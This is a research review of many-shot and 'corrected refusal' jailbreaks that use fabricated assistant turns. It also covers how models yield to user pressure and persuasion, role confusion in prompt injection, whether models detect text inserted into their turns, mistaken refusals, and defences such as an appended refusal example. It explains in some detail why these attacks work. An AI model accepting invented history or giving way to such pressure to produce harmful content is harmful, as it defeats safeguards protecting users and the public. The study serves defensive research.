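ΔZ(x) is the shift in the activations for the request x, and η is the step size. ∇L describes how the loss changes with the weights, where the loss measures how unlikely the example's answer is. ∇Z describes how the activations for x change with the weights. The sum runs over all N examples, and the weights do not actually change.

The comparison builds on a result by Dherin, Munn and colleagues in *Learning without training* (2025). In each of the blocks that make up a language model, an attention layer gathers information from the context and passes it to a second layer with fixed weights. They proved that one can delete part of the context and get exactly the same output by changing those weights.

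To illustrate with single numbers, suppose that for a certain token the attention layer outputs 2 without the context and 3 with it, and that the next weight is 4. With the context, the result is 4 × 3 = 12. Without it, a weight of 6 gives the same result, since 6 × 2 = 12, so the context has the same effect as adding 2 to the weight. For another token, the context might change the attention output from 5 to 4. The result with the context is then 4 × 4 = 16, and the equivalent weight is 16 / 5 = 3.2, a reduction of 0.8. Real fine-tuning applies one change to every token, whereas here the change differs from token to token. The model also never calculates these changes, which are only a mathematical description of what it does.

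The result also does not show that the changes resemble training on the examples. Dherin and colleagues point out that any series of additions to a weight can be written as gradient descent on a loss invented to fit. They proved a match with an ordinary training loss only for a simplified form of attention with specially chosen weights. To extend this to harmful fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues keep only the first-order effect of the change, and assume that the step is small and that activations vary smoothly with the weights. These approximations work best for small changes, but a successful jailbreak turns a refusal into an answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their account leaves out details of architecture, text generation, and how developers aligned each model.

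The formula also fits poorly with the drift it is meant to explain, because it divides by N and so averages the effects of the examples instead of adding them up. If each example would shift the request by 2 units, the shift is 2 with one example and still 2 with 16. For the shift to grow as it did in the experiment, the step size η would have to grow with the number of examples, which the formula does not explain.

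Order is a further difficulty for this account, because an average does not depend on which example comes first. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) used this point against the general idea that in-context learning is gradient descent. They gave LLaMA-7B eight examples of a news-classification task in ten different orders, and its predictions varied with the order, whereas ordinary gradient descent on the whole set would give the same result each time. They concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis". The same difficulty applies to harmful compliance, which changed by about 19 points when the examples were reordered for Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that Chen and colleagues studied. The result of training on one example at a time can depend on order, so a sequential version of the account might still hold.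 A direct test would be to fine-tune a model on the same demonstrations and compare the resulting shift with the one that the prompt produces.

The account treats each example as a question with a desired answer, so it doesn't represent a user's correction of a reply. It could be extended by treating both assistant turns in a corrected refusal as training examples. The refusal would push the model towards refusing by an amount a, and the later answer would push it towards complying by b. If a plain demonstration pushes the model towards complying by c, corrected refusals would raise compliance more only if b − a were greater than c. Since the answer is word for word the same in both versions, the correction would have to make its push considerably stronger. Nobody has published measurements of these pushes, but the method that Chen and colleagues used could provide them, by placing the same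 request after a plain demonstration, a refusal and a corrected refusal and comparing its position in each case.

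## How do models respond when a user corrects a refusal?

In a real conversation, a user who objects to a refusal may be right, because chat models refuse some harmless requests. Developers want models to revise a reply when someone points out a fault. The correction message in a fabricated exchange imitates this feedback. The imitation would help the attack only if models gave way to such objections and then applied them to later requests.

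### Mistaken refusals

*RefusalBench* (2026) tests models on biology research prompts. Three models refused more than half of the prompts in the lowest-risk group, all of which the researchers wrote to be legitimate. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of that group but only 51.9% of a riskier one, so risk alone does not explain its refusals. Jordan found that models now have little room to improve on older, more general tests of mistaken refusal, so the remaining problem may lie mostly in specialist subjects.

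Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, used a second model to correct such refusals. Both models started as copies of Llama-3.1-8B. The first model answers the user. The second reads the request and the answer, and writes feedback if it classifies the answer as unsafe or as a needless refusal. The first model then revises its answer once.

During training, an answer scores 1 if it is safe and not a needless refusal, and 0 otherwise. The feedback model's reward depends on how much its feedback changes that score:

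improvement = score(revised answer) − score(first answer)

An objection to a refusal can be good or bad, depending on the request. Suppose pancake recipes are forbidden but advice on storing pancakes is allowed. Refusing to give storage advice scores 0, so feedback that produces the advice has an improvement of 1. Refusing to give the recipe already scores 1, so feedback that produces the recipe has an improvement of −1. In the full reward, the improvement counts only if the feedback model judged the first answer correctly, so objecting to a proper refusal gets no reward.

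The table gives the percentage of harmless requests the system refused and the percentage of attacks that produced unsafe content. The averages cover two sets of harmless requests and three sets of attacks.

| Set-up | Mistaken refusals, OR-Bench | Mistaken refusals, average | Successful attacks, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 45.3 | 25.7 | 26.5 |
| Stock sentence naming the fault | 28.2 | 16.6 | 7.0 |
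| Written feedback, no training | 18.3 | 12.7 | 13.4 |
| Answering model trained alone, no feedback | 11.9 | 8.6 | 12.2 |
| Both models trained together | 9.9 | 7.6 | 3.7 |

The stock sentence is the closest match to the correction message in *PANDAS*. It told the model only to avoid needless refusal, or unsafe content. Although the researchers used correct labels to decide when to send it, it removed only about 38% of the mistaken refusals on OR-Bench, compared with about 60% for written feedback from an untrained copy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model needs a reason before it will write something that looks risky. In the maths experiments by Alazraki and colleagues, by contrast, unexplained mistakes worked better than explained ones. A bare complaint may therefore work less well against refusals than research on maths would suggest.

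Training only the answering model achieved most of the reduction in mistaken refusals. Adding the second model mainly helped protect against attacks, but an untrained second model could make answers less safe. On StrongREJECT, one of the attack sets, Llama gave no unsafe answers by itself but gave them to 3.8% of requests after feedback from an untrained model.

### What a complaint can establish

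Developers also use complaints from real users as training data. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on data from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A reward model scores replies, and developers use the scores to train a chat model to produce higher-scoring ones. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 17% expressed dissatisfaction with the previous reply and 1% satisfaction. Some of the dissatisfied users were complaining about correct refusals.

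The team used another language model to look for such cases and corrected about 572 labels in a dataset of 186,000. Given a sensitive request, a refusal and an answer, the smaller reward model correctly preferred the refusal 90.4% of the time when trained with the corrected labels and 28.5% when trained without them. On ordinary requests, where it should prefer the answer, it did so 72.0% of the time with the corrections and 97.0% without them. Without the corrections, the model had learned to favour answering almost regardless of the request.

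The effect seems surprisingly large for 0.3% of the labels, and its exact size is doubtful. Removing a different step, unrelated to refusals, also lowered the 90.4% figure, to 68.3%. Removing both steps gave 39.7%, which is better than the result of removing the refusal check alone.

Most user complaints are not about refusals. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that refusals made up less than 3% of replies in two collections of conversations, and were about as common before complaints as before other messages. Praise can also mislead. The prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and when the researchers read them, they found users thanking models for going along with improper requests.

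A user is usually the best judge of whether a reply was what they wanted. Whether the model should have answered at all is a separate question, which depends on the request and the rules that apply to it. A complaint is evidence that a refusal was mistaken only if users complain more often about mistaken refusals than about justified ones:

odds(mistaken | complaint) = odds(mistaken) × P(complaint | mistaken) / P(complaint | justified)

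As an invented example, suppose that 20% of refusals are mistaken, and that users complain about 60% of mistaken refusals and 50% of justified ones. A complaint then raises the probability that the refusal was mistaken from 20% to only 23%.

A correction can be much more informative when it gives a reason. If a model mistakes a question about storing pancakes for a request for a recipe, the user can point out the error, and the model can check by rereading the question. In a fabricated exchange, the correction is only a complaint that the reply did not address the question. This is true of every refusal, justified or not, so it gives the model nothing to check.

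Models can also receive feedback that they should have refused. In one task from *Seq@K* (2026), a test of how models revise their work, the assistant had instructions to decline off-topic questions, so declining was the right reply even if an answer might have been useful. The assistant answered one anyway. After feedback on this mistake, GPT-5.2 failed to decline in five successive attempts, while Gemini 3 Flash declined on its fourth.

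### Yielding to pressure

The most detailed measurements of how models yield come from cases where a user insists on a particular answer or opinion. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, asked eight models 200 questions with extended reasoning switched off. A scripted user then pushed a wrong answer, or a position on an open question, for three more turns. The push kept the same wording and came either alone, after a fallacious argument or after an emotional appeal.

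When users simply repeated the answer they were pushing for, models ended up adopting it in 15.0% of conversations. Fallacious arguments (12.9%) and emotional appeals (13.2%) worked no better. Of the adoptions that lasted to the end of the conversation, 84% began at the first push. These made up about 11% of all conversations, while those that began at the second and third pushes made up roughly 1% each.

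The rates behind these averages varied widely by kind of question. Models adopted the answer the user pushed for in 1.3% of conversations about well-established facts, 29.7% of those about hard logic puzzles and 77.0% of those about personal choices. On the hard puzzles, they gave in 35.5% of the time when they could not solve the puzzle and 3.5% when they could. The researchers also ran two of the models with maximum reasoning, and neither gave in on any puzzle or maths problem.

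Much of this yielding therefore happens because the model doesn't know the answer, which is rarely why it refuses a harmful request. A model trained to withhold a pancake recipe, for example, does not become less sure of its rule when the recipe is complicated. The closest comparison in the study is with contested political questions, where training discourages models from taking sides. The adoption rate on those questions averaged 13.1% but ranged from 0.4% for Grok 4.3 to 51.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so an average across models would be a poor guide to how any one model responds when a user objects to a refusal.

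In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) seem to disagree with Yang and colleagues about the effect of emotion. They had language models play users in ethically difficult conversations, and found that chatbots failed more often as the users became more emotional, sometimes by setting weaker limits. But the simulated users also began to make excuses and challenge the assistant as the conversation went on, so emotion, argument and length increased together. Yang and colleagues changed only the emotional framing, so their study is the better test of emotion's effect.

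*Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) included requests that a model should decline, such as one for a false doctor's note and one for fake customer reviews. Sixty models each received four scripted messages per scene, with the user insisting more at each turn. For the note, 94% of failures came in the first reply, before the user had applied any pressure, as did 79% of failures for the reviews. Most failures therefore came from models that had not first refused.

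Across all the scenes, newer and more capable models gave way less often, with a rank correlation of about −0.65 between capability and how often a model gave way. Parikh decided which position a model should keep in each scene, and some of those choices are debatable. But the trend remained when he counted only the clearest failures in the scenes where the user wanted encouragement.

### Arguing with a refusal

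*LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) studies something closer to a corrected refusal. One language model played a user asking for an essay that denies something well established, such as evolution or the Holocaust. The simulated user wrote its own messages over five turns. If the other model refused, the simulated user added new arguments and changed how it presented the task. Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.5-397B and Grok 4.20 each played both roles, in 540 conversations altogether.

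The last column of the table counts only conversations in which the model had not yet written an essay, and gives the share of those in which it wrote one at that point.

| Turn | Essay produced by this turn | New essays among remaining conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% |
| 2 | 22% | 17% |
| 3 | 26% | 5% |
| 4 and 5 | about 28% | about 3% |

The first round of persuasion had the most effect, as in the study of pushed answers. In the ChatGPT logs that Deshmukh and colleagues studied, repeating a refused request in the same thread worked 7% of the time, compared with 17% for the second turn here. The models and requests were too different to attribute the whole gap to the arguments.

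Models produced an essay in 59% of conversations about creationism but in only one of 90 about Holocaust denial, partly because Qwen, when playing the user, refused to request an essay on that topic. Opus produced essays in 51% of its conversations, Qwen in 24% and Grok in 11%. These rates include essays with disclaimers and essays that the model later withdrew. They also reflect repeated attempts at persuasion, so for these requests they are closer to an upper limit on compliance after a single bare complaint than to an estimate of it.

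An older model, Qwen2.5-7B, produced essays in at least 78% of conversations, whichever model argued with it. Plain many-shot jailbreaking fails on the same model for about 95% of AdvBench requests. The two results are not directly comparable, because AdvBench requests are generally more dangerous than an essay on a flat earth, but they suggest that a model can give way easily to argument and still resist a long list of invented examples.

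A user can also get past a refusal by arguing, without changing the model's position. In a companion study, *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick refused in 29.8% of conversations where the user asked for its opinion. When the user argued for a view, every model's refusal rate fell to 1% or less. A model can respond to an argument without accepting it, and these requests were for opinions, not for anything dangerous.

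### Learning from criticism

A model can comply after a user corrects its refusal without learning anything from the exchange. The correction affects how the model responds to later requests only if it also applies the criticism to them.

Several teams have tested whether models learn from scores in the prompt. Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, found that models could learn classification tasks this way but were bad at working out what their errors implied. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, showed models their earlier attempts at a task with a score for each, and the replies improved as more attempts were added. They concluded that models can learn by trial and error within a prompt, as they do through reinforcement learning in training.

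In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores caused the improvement. On coding problems and simulated science tasks, a model improved almost as much with reversed, random or no scores as with true ones. They then gave six models identical sets of earlier attempts and changed only the scores. The true scores helped, and helped more than both kinds of false score, in only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem.

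The attempts themselves had a larger effect, because the model copied them. Qwen-3.5-9B reproduced one of its ten earlier programs 16.3% of the time without seeing them, and 30.5% of the time when it saw them with their true scores. Marking every program as a failure lowered the rate only to about 27%, and telling the model to try something different left it at about 30%.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found an even stronger version of this in six small models that use software tools. After a command failed, the researchers left the command and its error message in the prompt. All six models became more likely to write the same command again, and they repeated it exactly in 19% of cases, up from none before the failure. The effect was nearly the same when a neutral message replaced the error, so the models were mostly copying the command regardless of the feedback.

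If models treat refusals as they treat failed programs, a complaint would do little to stop them from copying an invented refusal. That would count against the idea that corrected refusals work by marking refusal as a mistake. The position of the harmful answer cannot explain why adding a refusal and a correction would help. When Kwon and colleagues moved the best program to the end of the list, the model copied it 13.2% of the time instead of 3.0%, so putting the harmful answer last may also help the attacker. But the answer comes last in both a corrected refusal and a plain demonstration.

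Written feedback may help a model more than a score, at least when the model is repairing the reply the feedback is about. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked models to improve replies that real users had complained about. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 70% of cases without seeing the complaint and 89% with it, while Qwen3-8B went from 26% to 53%. The judge model's verdicts on these real conversations agreed only weakly with human verdicts. Agreement was much better on replies where the researchers had planted the errors, and feedback again helped both models.

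Developers can also train models to learn from corrections. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) treats this as a separate skill, which a student model practises with a teacher that gives hints but withholds the answer. Older results may therefore understate how much newer models learn from a correction.

### From one request to the next

In a corrected refusal, the complaint is about one request, but the attacker wants it to make the model comply with another. There is limited evidence that models carry the complaint over in this way.

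Kwon and colleagues gave the model attempts at a different problem from the one it had to solve. On one set of coding tasks, its average score was 0.122, compared with 0.250 when the attempts were at the same problem. Corrected refusals might transfer better, because a lesson about when to refuse could apply to many requests, while a program that solves one problem is often useless for the next.

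*CoMMET* (2026), which tests how well models understand people's thoughts and motives, includes a closer match to a corrected refusal. After a wrong answer, the researchers told the model only that it was wrong, then asked the next question about the same story. They report that this sometimes made the model pay closer attention to the story. They measured the share of wrong answers followed by a right one, but some of those next answers would have been right without feedback.

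In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) found that models they trained to use a teacher's feedback on maths problems also became better at using feedback on coding problems, and vice versa. The models carried over the skill of using feedback, which is different from applying an old correction to a new request. The model that Tandon and colleagues trained did apply old corrections to new cases, but it had help that the target of an attack would lack.

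Many corrections should not change how a model responds in other conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to classify real complaints, and only 47.9% were classified as containing anything that should apply to every user who asked the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it should have been vegan, the complaint shows that person's preference rather than a flaw in the recipe. Even fewer complaints would apply to a different question.

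A correction should carry over to some later requests in the same conversation. A user who has explained that a question about storing pancakes is not a request for a recipe should not have to explain it again when asking about storing soup. The explanation also limits the correction to questions about storage, so it doesn't extend to requests for recipes. A complaint that gives no reason sets no such limit, and a model that generalised from it would have no basis for deciding which other refusals to drop.

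No published study appears to have tested how models respond when a user corrects a real refusal. An experiment could start with conversations in which a model refused to give a pancake recipe, the user complained, and the model then gave the recipe. The researchers would next ask for a soup recipe and record whether the model refused again. They would also make the soup request in a copy of each conversation that kept the pancake recipe but left out the refusal and the complaint. This would be fairer than a comparison with all other conversations, because a model that gave in once may have been more willing to answer from the start. If the model answered more often in the full version, the refusal or the complaint had made it more likely to answer. A third version, with a neutral remark in place of the complaint, would show whether the complaint was responsible.

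## Why does a model accept turns that never happened?

A chat model normally keeps nothing from one reply to the next, so it has only the text in the current request to go on. When that text contains a fabricated refusal, the model has no memory to check whether it actually refused.

Developers' interfaces are designed to let them write the model's earlier turns. Anthropic's current guide for programmers, *Using the Messages API*, describes the service as stateless by default, meaning that the developer's software sends the full conversation with every request. The guide adds that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude". OpenAI's *Conversation state* gives sample code for constructing a past conversation by hand. Developers have ordinary reasons to do this, such as showing the model what a good answer looks like.

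Some services now keep the conversation history on the provider's servers. Google's *Interactions API* stores it by default for 55 days on the paid tier and one day on the free tier, although developers can still resend the whole conversation. OpenAI also offers stored conversations, but a developer can start one with up to 20 ready-made items, including assistant messages. According to OpenAI's reference page *Create a conversation*, messages with the assistant role "are presumed to have been generated by the model". A stored history could help a provider check where a turn came from, but the model still receives only text.

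Anthropic's models newer than the Claude 4.5 generation reject any request that ends with an assistant message for the model to continue. This does not block fabricated earlier turns, because a request containing them still ends with the user's message.

### Real assistant turns and written dialogues

An attacker with API access can set the assistant's earlier replies directly (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Dialogue Injection Attack*). The software then puts a real assistant marker in front of each invented reply. If the attacker instead writes a whole dialogue inside one user message, the software marks all of it as the user's text.

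Anil and colleagues sent their dialogue as a single query with speaker names. Because the attack needed programming access, those names may have served as real turn markers on some models. Ma and colleagues describe fabricated exchanges between the user and the model, which could mean either dialogue written inside one query or separate turns. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, clearly used real assistant turns to test whether models notice invented replies.

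In a real assistant turn, the role marker and the wording both indicate that the assistant is speaking. In a dialogue inside a user message, these signals conflict because the wording indicates the assistant but the marker indicates the user.

### Whom does the model take to be speaking?

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied what happens when the two signals conflict. They put each passage of ordinary web text under five labels in turn: system, user, assistant, the model's private reasoning, and tool (text that a program returns, such as the contents of a web page).

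For each version, they recorded the model's activations and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to work out the label from them. The passages were identical under all five labels, so the probe could not learn to rely on topic or style. It had to learn what the label itself does to the activations. Given the activations h for a token t, the probe assigns a probability to each role, for example

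Userness(t) = P(user | h_t)

Ye and colleagues then applied the probes to real conversations. In one about gardening, GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% with the entire conversation labeled as user text.

They repeated the test on four models with 200 conversations from public collections, putting user-written text under a tool label. The probability of "user" stayed between 76% and 88%, and the probability of "tool" never exceeded 20%. If the label alone determined the result, the probability of "user" would have fallen to about zero. The label did have some effect, since changing it from user to tool on one model lowered the probability of "user" from 99.7% to 87.6%.

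Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles does not exist inside the model, but these results don't establish that. The probes learned to tell the labels apart on neutral text, so the models must represent them somehow. A high "user" score shows that style strongly affects the activations the probe reads, but a model could still track the label in another way.

The reasoning scores do help predict behaviour. The team's attack inserts text that imitates a model's reasoning into a less trusted part of the prompt. It succeeded in 9% of attempts with the lowest scores and 90% of those with the highest. When another model reworded the text but kept its argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

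If the finding extends to corrected refusals, a model may treat an invented refusal in its usual style as the assistant's, even inside a user message. A refusal in a real assistant turn is already labelled "assistant", so it doesn't depend on this confusion. But no known study has probed a corrected refusal, and the four models, with 20 to 120 billion weights, do not include Llama-3.1-8B. The stock refusals in *PANDAS* may also be less convincing than a model's own.

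### Can a model tell that it did not write something?

The role probes would also classify a different model's reply as an assistant turn, so they do not measure whether a model treats a turn as its own.

Without a record of its replies, a model has only indirect evidence of who wrote them. If an attacker happened to write exactly what the model would have written, the prompt would be identical to one from a real conversation, and no model could tell the two apart. The evidence lies in how likely the model was to produce the turn:

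odds(invented | turn) = odds(invented) × P(turn | invented) / P(turn | model)

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model answers 2% of harmful questions at once and, after refusing, gives in to 10% of complaints. Suppose also that an attacker always writes the same kind of demonstration. A plain demonstration then multiplies the odds that the history is invented by 1 / 0.02, or 50, while a corrected refusal multiplies them by 1 / (0.98 × 0.10), or about 10.

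A corrected refusal is therefore the less suspicious of the two, which fits the idea that it makes the conversation look more realistic. But 32 demonstrations of either kind would be overwhelming evidence that the conversation was made up, and changing one would barely weaken that evidence. Many-shot jailbreaking still works on some models, so those models either don't detect the fabrication or detect it and comply anyway.

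Models do process their own text differently. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts, then gave every model all five sets of answers to read. They measured entropy, which is low when a model is confident about the next token:

H = −Σ p · log p

The sum is over all possible next tokens, and p is each token's probability. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. In further tests, the gap was close to zero in models with about two billion weights and largest in those with about 70 billion.

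Part of this effect occurs because a model becomes less confident after reading a token it did not expect, and its own text contains fewer such tokens. The effect need not involve any notion of authorship.

When G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B directly whether someone had inserted the start of its answer, its reply depended on its stored activations for the prompt. In one case, the prompt asked it to choose any food, and the researchers began its answer with a few words about haggis. The model reported an insertion. The researchers then replaced its stored activations for the prompt with those from a prompt that asked about haggis. Across five such topics, this replacement lowered the probability of reporting an insertion from between 56% and 99% to below 1% on four topics and 16% on the fifth. Changing only the part of the activations that tracks surprise and entropy made no difference.

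The model therefore seems to compare the answer with the one it was about to give. If it does the same with earlier turns, it should accept an invented refusal of a harmful question, because a safety-trained model would have refused, but it should detect the invented answer.

### How often models notice

Wang and colleagues tested invented earlier turns on harmless preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted a reply arguing for the other option, had the user ask for a final choice, and afterwards asked the model whether any of its earlier text had been inserted.

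Claude Opus 4.5 answered yes in 9% of these cases, and never when the text was its own. It detected about 35% of insertions when the researchers supplied the opening of its current answer instead, so a complete earlier turn was much harder to detect. The table shows how its answers about authorship related to its final choices. The figures in the last column and the first row are approximate because two of the four were calculated by subtraction.

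| | Returned to its own preference | Kept to the invented preference |
|---|---|---|
| Said that text was inserted | 5% | 4% |
| Said that it wrote everything | 28% | 63% |

Opus kept to the invented preference in about two-thirds of cases. When it returned to its own preference, it usually didn't identify the invented reply as one it hadn't written. When another model reworded the insertions, Opus became much more likely to notice them but hardly more likely to resist them. Its resistance depended mainly on whether the inserted text contradicted its preference.

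The team also tried moral questions and statements about seeking power. Opus resisted more often, but almost never denied writing the inserted text. For instance, after an invented reply condemning waking a niece for school, Opus reversed the verdict and described its first response as "overthinking". A model that accepts an invented turn as its own mistake might also accept an invented refusal as a mistake, as the attacker intends. It might equally decide that the harmful answer was the mistake.

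In another test, 14 models rated how likely it was that a given assistant turn came from a different source than the rest of the conversation. Llama-3.1-8B, the only model on which anyone has tested corrected refusals separately, did no better than guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, rating the replaced turn higher than an original one in about 80% of comparisons. When simply asked to continue, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of replies.

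The original turns in that test came from public datasets, so the test measured whether a turn matched its neighbours. In a fabricated history, the attacker may have written every assistant turn, leaving no genuine one for comparison.

### Accepting the history or continuing it anyway

A model might detect that a history is invented and still continue the pattern. Base models continue whatever text they receive, and a chat model could do the same without treating any of it as its own past. The 4% of cases in which Opus reported an insertion but kept to the invented preference seem to fit this explanation. There may be more such cases among the 63%, because Opus detected more insertions when it could reason first or had a fuller explanation of how people insert text. But Opus answered the question about authorship after making its final choice, so its answers do not show what it had detected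 when it chose.

Role probes cannot distinguish between the two views, because both predict a high "assistant" score for an invented reply in a real assistant turn. Researchers would need a probe for authorship. They could train it on the target model's and other models' replies to the same questions, all in real assistant turns, and then read it just before the target model responds to the final request.

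If the model complies because it accepts the history as its own, harmful compliance should fall as the probe more strongly indicates that the turns were invented. If the model merely continues the pattern, compliance could stay high even when that indication is strong. A correlation would not be enough to establish the cause, because an oddly worded demonstration may be both easier to recognise and less effective. The researchers would also have to push the activations towards "invented" without changing the prompt, and compare the result with an equally large push in an unrelated direction. G. and Lindsey show why this step is necessary. They could read a model's entropy from its activations, but pushing along the directions that tracked it barely changed the output's entropy.

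An easier test would change what the model is told. Wang and colleagues warned Opus in advance that someone might have inserted text, and its resistance to opposing preferences rose by 17 to 45 percentage points. But the warning also included an instruction not to let such text steer it, so the rise could come from the instruction instead of the information about authorship. Experimenters could separate the two by telling the model, before the same corrected refusals, either that the assistant wrote its earlier replies or that someone else did, without adding any instruction. A difference in harmful compliance would show that information about authorship affects the model. If there were no difference, and a follow-up question confirmed that the model had taken in the statement, any effect on compliance would come from the pattern itself, regardless of who the model was told had written it.

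## Which defences hold against it?

No published study appears to have tested a defence against corrected refusals alone. The closest evidence comes from tests of defences against the full PANDAS method and plain many-shot jailbreaking. In those tests, a safety instruction at the start of the prompt stopped working as the attack grew longer, while extra training and a refusal example at the end of the prompt worked much better.

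### Reminders, filters and scrambled text

Ma and colleagues tried four simple defences on Llama-3.1-8B, using 50 AdvBench requests with three attempts at each. The table gives the success rate of PANDAS in percent, as scored by Llama Guard.

| Defence | 8 shots | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 74 | 62 |
| Safety reminder | 4 | 72 | 70 |
| Filter for unnatural text | 18 | 74 | 62 |
| Retokenization | 18 | 74 | 78 |
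| SmoothLLM | 0 | 78 | 70 |

The reminder is a system message telling the model to follow safety rules. With eight demonstrations, it cut the number of successful requests from nine to two. With 64, the number fell only from 37 to 36, and with 128 it rose from 31 to 35. That rise could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the reminder still helped. Adding it takes almost no effort, so a developer may as well include it, but these results give little reason to rely on it against a long prompt.

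The filter measures perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) · Σ log p(token i) ]

Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability that the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. For a string of random characters, it might be in the thousands. A perplexity filter can catch attacks that add an optimised string of odd characters, but a fabricated conversation is fluent text. Stock refusals and complaints are especially easy to predict, so adding them would hardly raise a prompt's perplexity. A threshold strict enough to block such prompts would also block many normal messages.

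Chen and colleagues found that a perplexity filter helped slightly on the same model, reducing PANDAS's success rate on AdvBench from 96% to 86%. The filter also needs an extra pass over the prompt, which added about 0.9 seconds with 64 shots.

Retokenization and SmoothLLM both scramble the prompt. Retokenization splits words into unusual pieces, while SmoothLLM makes several copies with random character changes and uses the majority reply. Both are suited to stopping attacks that depend on an exact string. A long run of demonstrations repeats the same pattern, which probably survives damage to individual words. SmoothLLM stopped all nine successes with eight demonstrations, but it prevented none of the increase in successes with 64 or 128.

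Retokenization also made one of the two judges unreliable. The judge that checks for a list of refusal phrases counted every reply as a successful attack, even with eight plain demonstrations, where Llama Guard found harmful content for only 6% of requests. Ma and colleagues report that the model began to copy the scrambling in its own replies, which would stop a refusal from matching any phrase on the list.

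### A refusal example after the request

Chen and colleagues propose a defence called SafeEnd, which adds the same single exchange after every real request, whatever the model. In this exchange, an invented user asks for something harmful and an invented assistant refuses. The table shows the success rate of PANDAS in percent, with 32 shots.

| Model | HarmBench, no defence | HarmBench, refusal appended | AdvBench, no defence | AdvBench, refusal appended |
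|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.0 | 4.5 | 96.0 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.0 | 3.8 | 50.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o | 10.5 | 4.7 | 10.6 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.8 | 4.5 | 10.6 | 4.3 |

These are by far the best reported results against PANDAS, but the paper's description of the attack doesn't mention corrected refusals, so the version tested may have lacked them. The conflicting HarmBench baselines for Qwen mentioned earlier, 39.5% and 22.0% with 32 plain demonstrations, also come from Chen and colleagues. The defended rates are so low that this discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion for the two open models. On GPT-4o and Gemini, the attack succeeded much less often even without a defence, so there was much less harmful compliance to prevent.

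The defence seems to have little effect on harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of safe requests that sound dangerous, mistaken refusals rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on Llama and from 19.3% to 19.7% on Qwen. On OKTest, a similar set, they rose from 8.0% to 8.4% on Llama and from 1.6% to 3.2% on Qwen. The extra text added about 0.05 seconds. Scores on maths and science tests fell by at most half a point, so the model evidently still responds to the user's request rather than to the appended exchange.

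Llama's rate of 4.5% on HarmBench is suspiciously low, however. Even with no attack, this model answers 21% to 26% of HarmBench requests, depending on the version of Ma and colleagues' paper, and most of the requests it answers concern copyright. If Chen and colleagues used the same requests, the appended refusal makes the model stricter than it normally is. They may instead have left out the copyright requests.

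The defence rests on Chen and colleagues' comparison of a prompt with training. If harmful demonstrations shift the model's activations for the request x in one direction, the refusal should shift them back:

ΔZ(x) ≈ ΔZ_harm(x) + ΔZ_safe(x)

One refusal can outweigh 32 or more harmful answers only if its effect is much larger than that of each answer. Chen and colleagues argue that it is, because safety training maps many different harmful requests to one narrow region of refusal, so a refusal has a concentrated effect while harmful answers have scattered ones. They did not measure the two effects separately.

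The equation also has a timing problem. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so a refusal that comes after the request cannot change the request's activations, and ΔZ_safe(x) would be zero at those tokens. The refusal can affect only what comes later, including the start of the model's reply. A simpler explanation is that the model gives most weight to the latest example, as Dai and Patel found when they reordered their examples.

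Chen and colleagues' test of where to place the refusal supports this. Without a defence, plain demonstrations succeeded on 63.5% of HarmBench requests on Llama. The rate was 58.0% with the refusal at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end.

The refusal's position may also explain why this defence helps when an early refusal example might help an attack. Dozens of compliant answers follow an early refusal, so the conversation shows an assistant that refused once and then stopped refusing, whereas none follow a refusal at the end. The stronger influence of recent examples explains why the early refusal did little to reduce harmful compliance, but not why it would increase it, and the apparent increase was small enough to be chance.

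The model's operator has to add the exchange, because an attacker with API access writes everything before it. The exchange is also fixed and public. Chen and colleagues call for tests against attackers who adapt to the defence, which would show how much its strength depends on attackers not expecting it.

### Training against many-shot prompts

Developers can also train a model on the attack. Anil and colleagues found that this only delayed many-shot jailbreaking. In their power law, training raised the starting value C but left the exponent α unchanged. If α is 0.5, doubling C means an attacker needs four times as many shots to reach the same probability of a harmful reply. This helps only if the context window is too short to hold that many shots.

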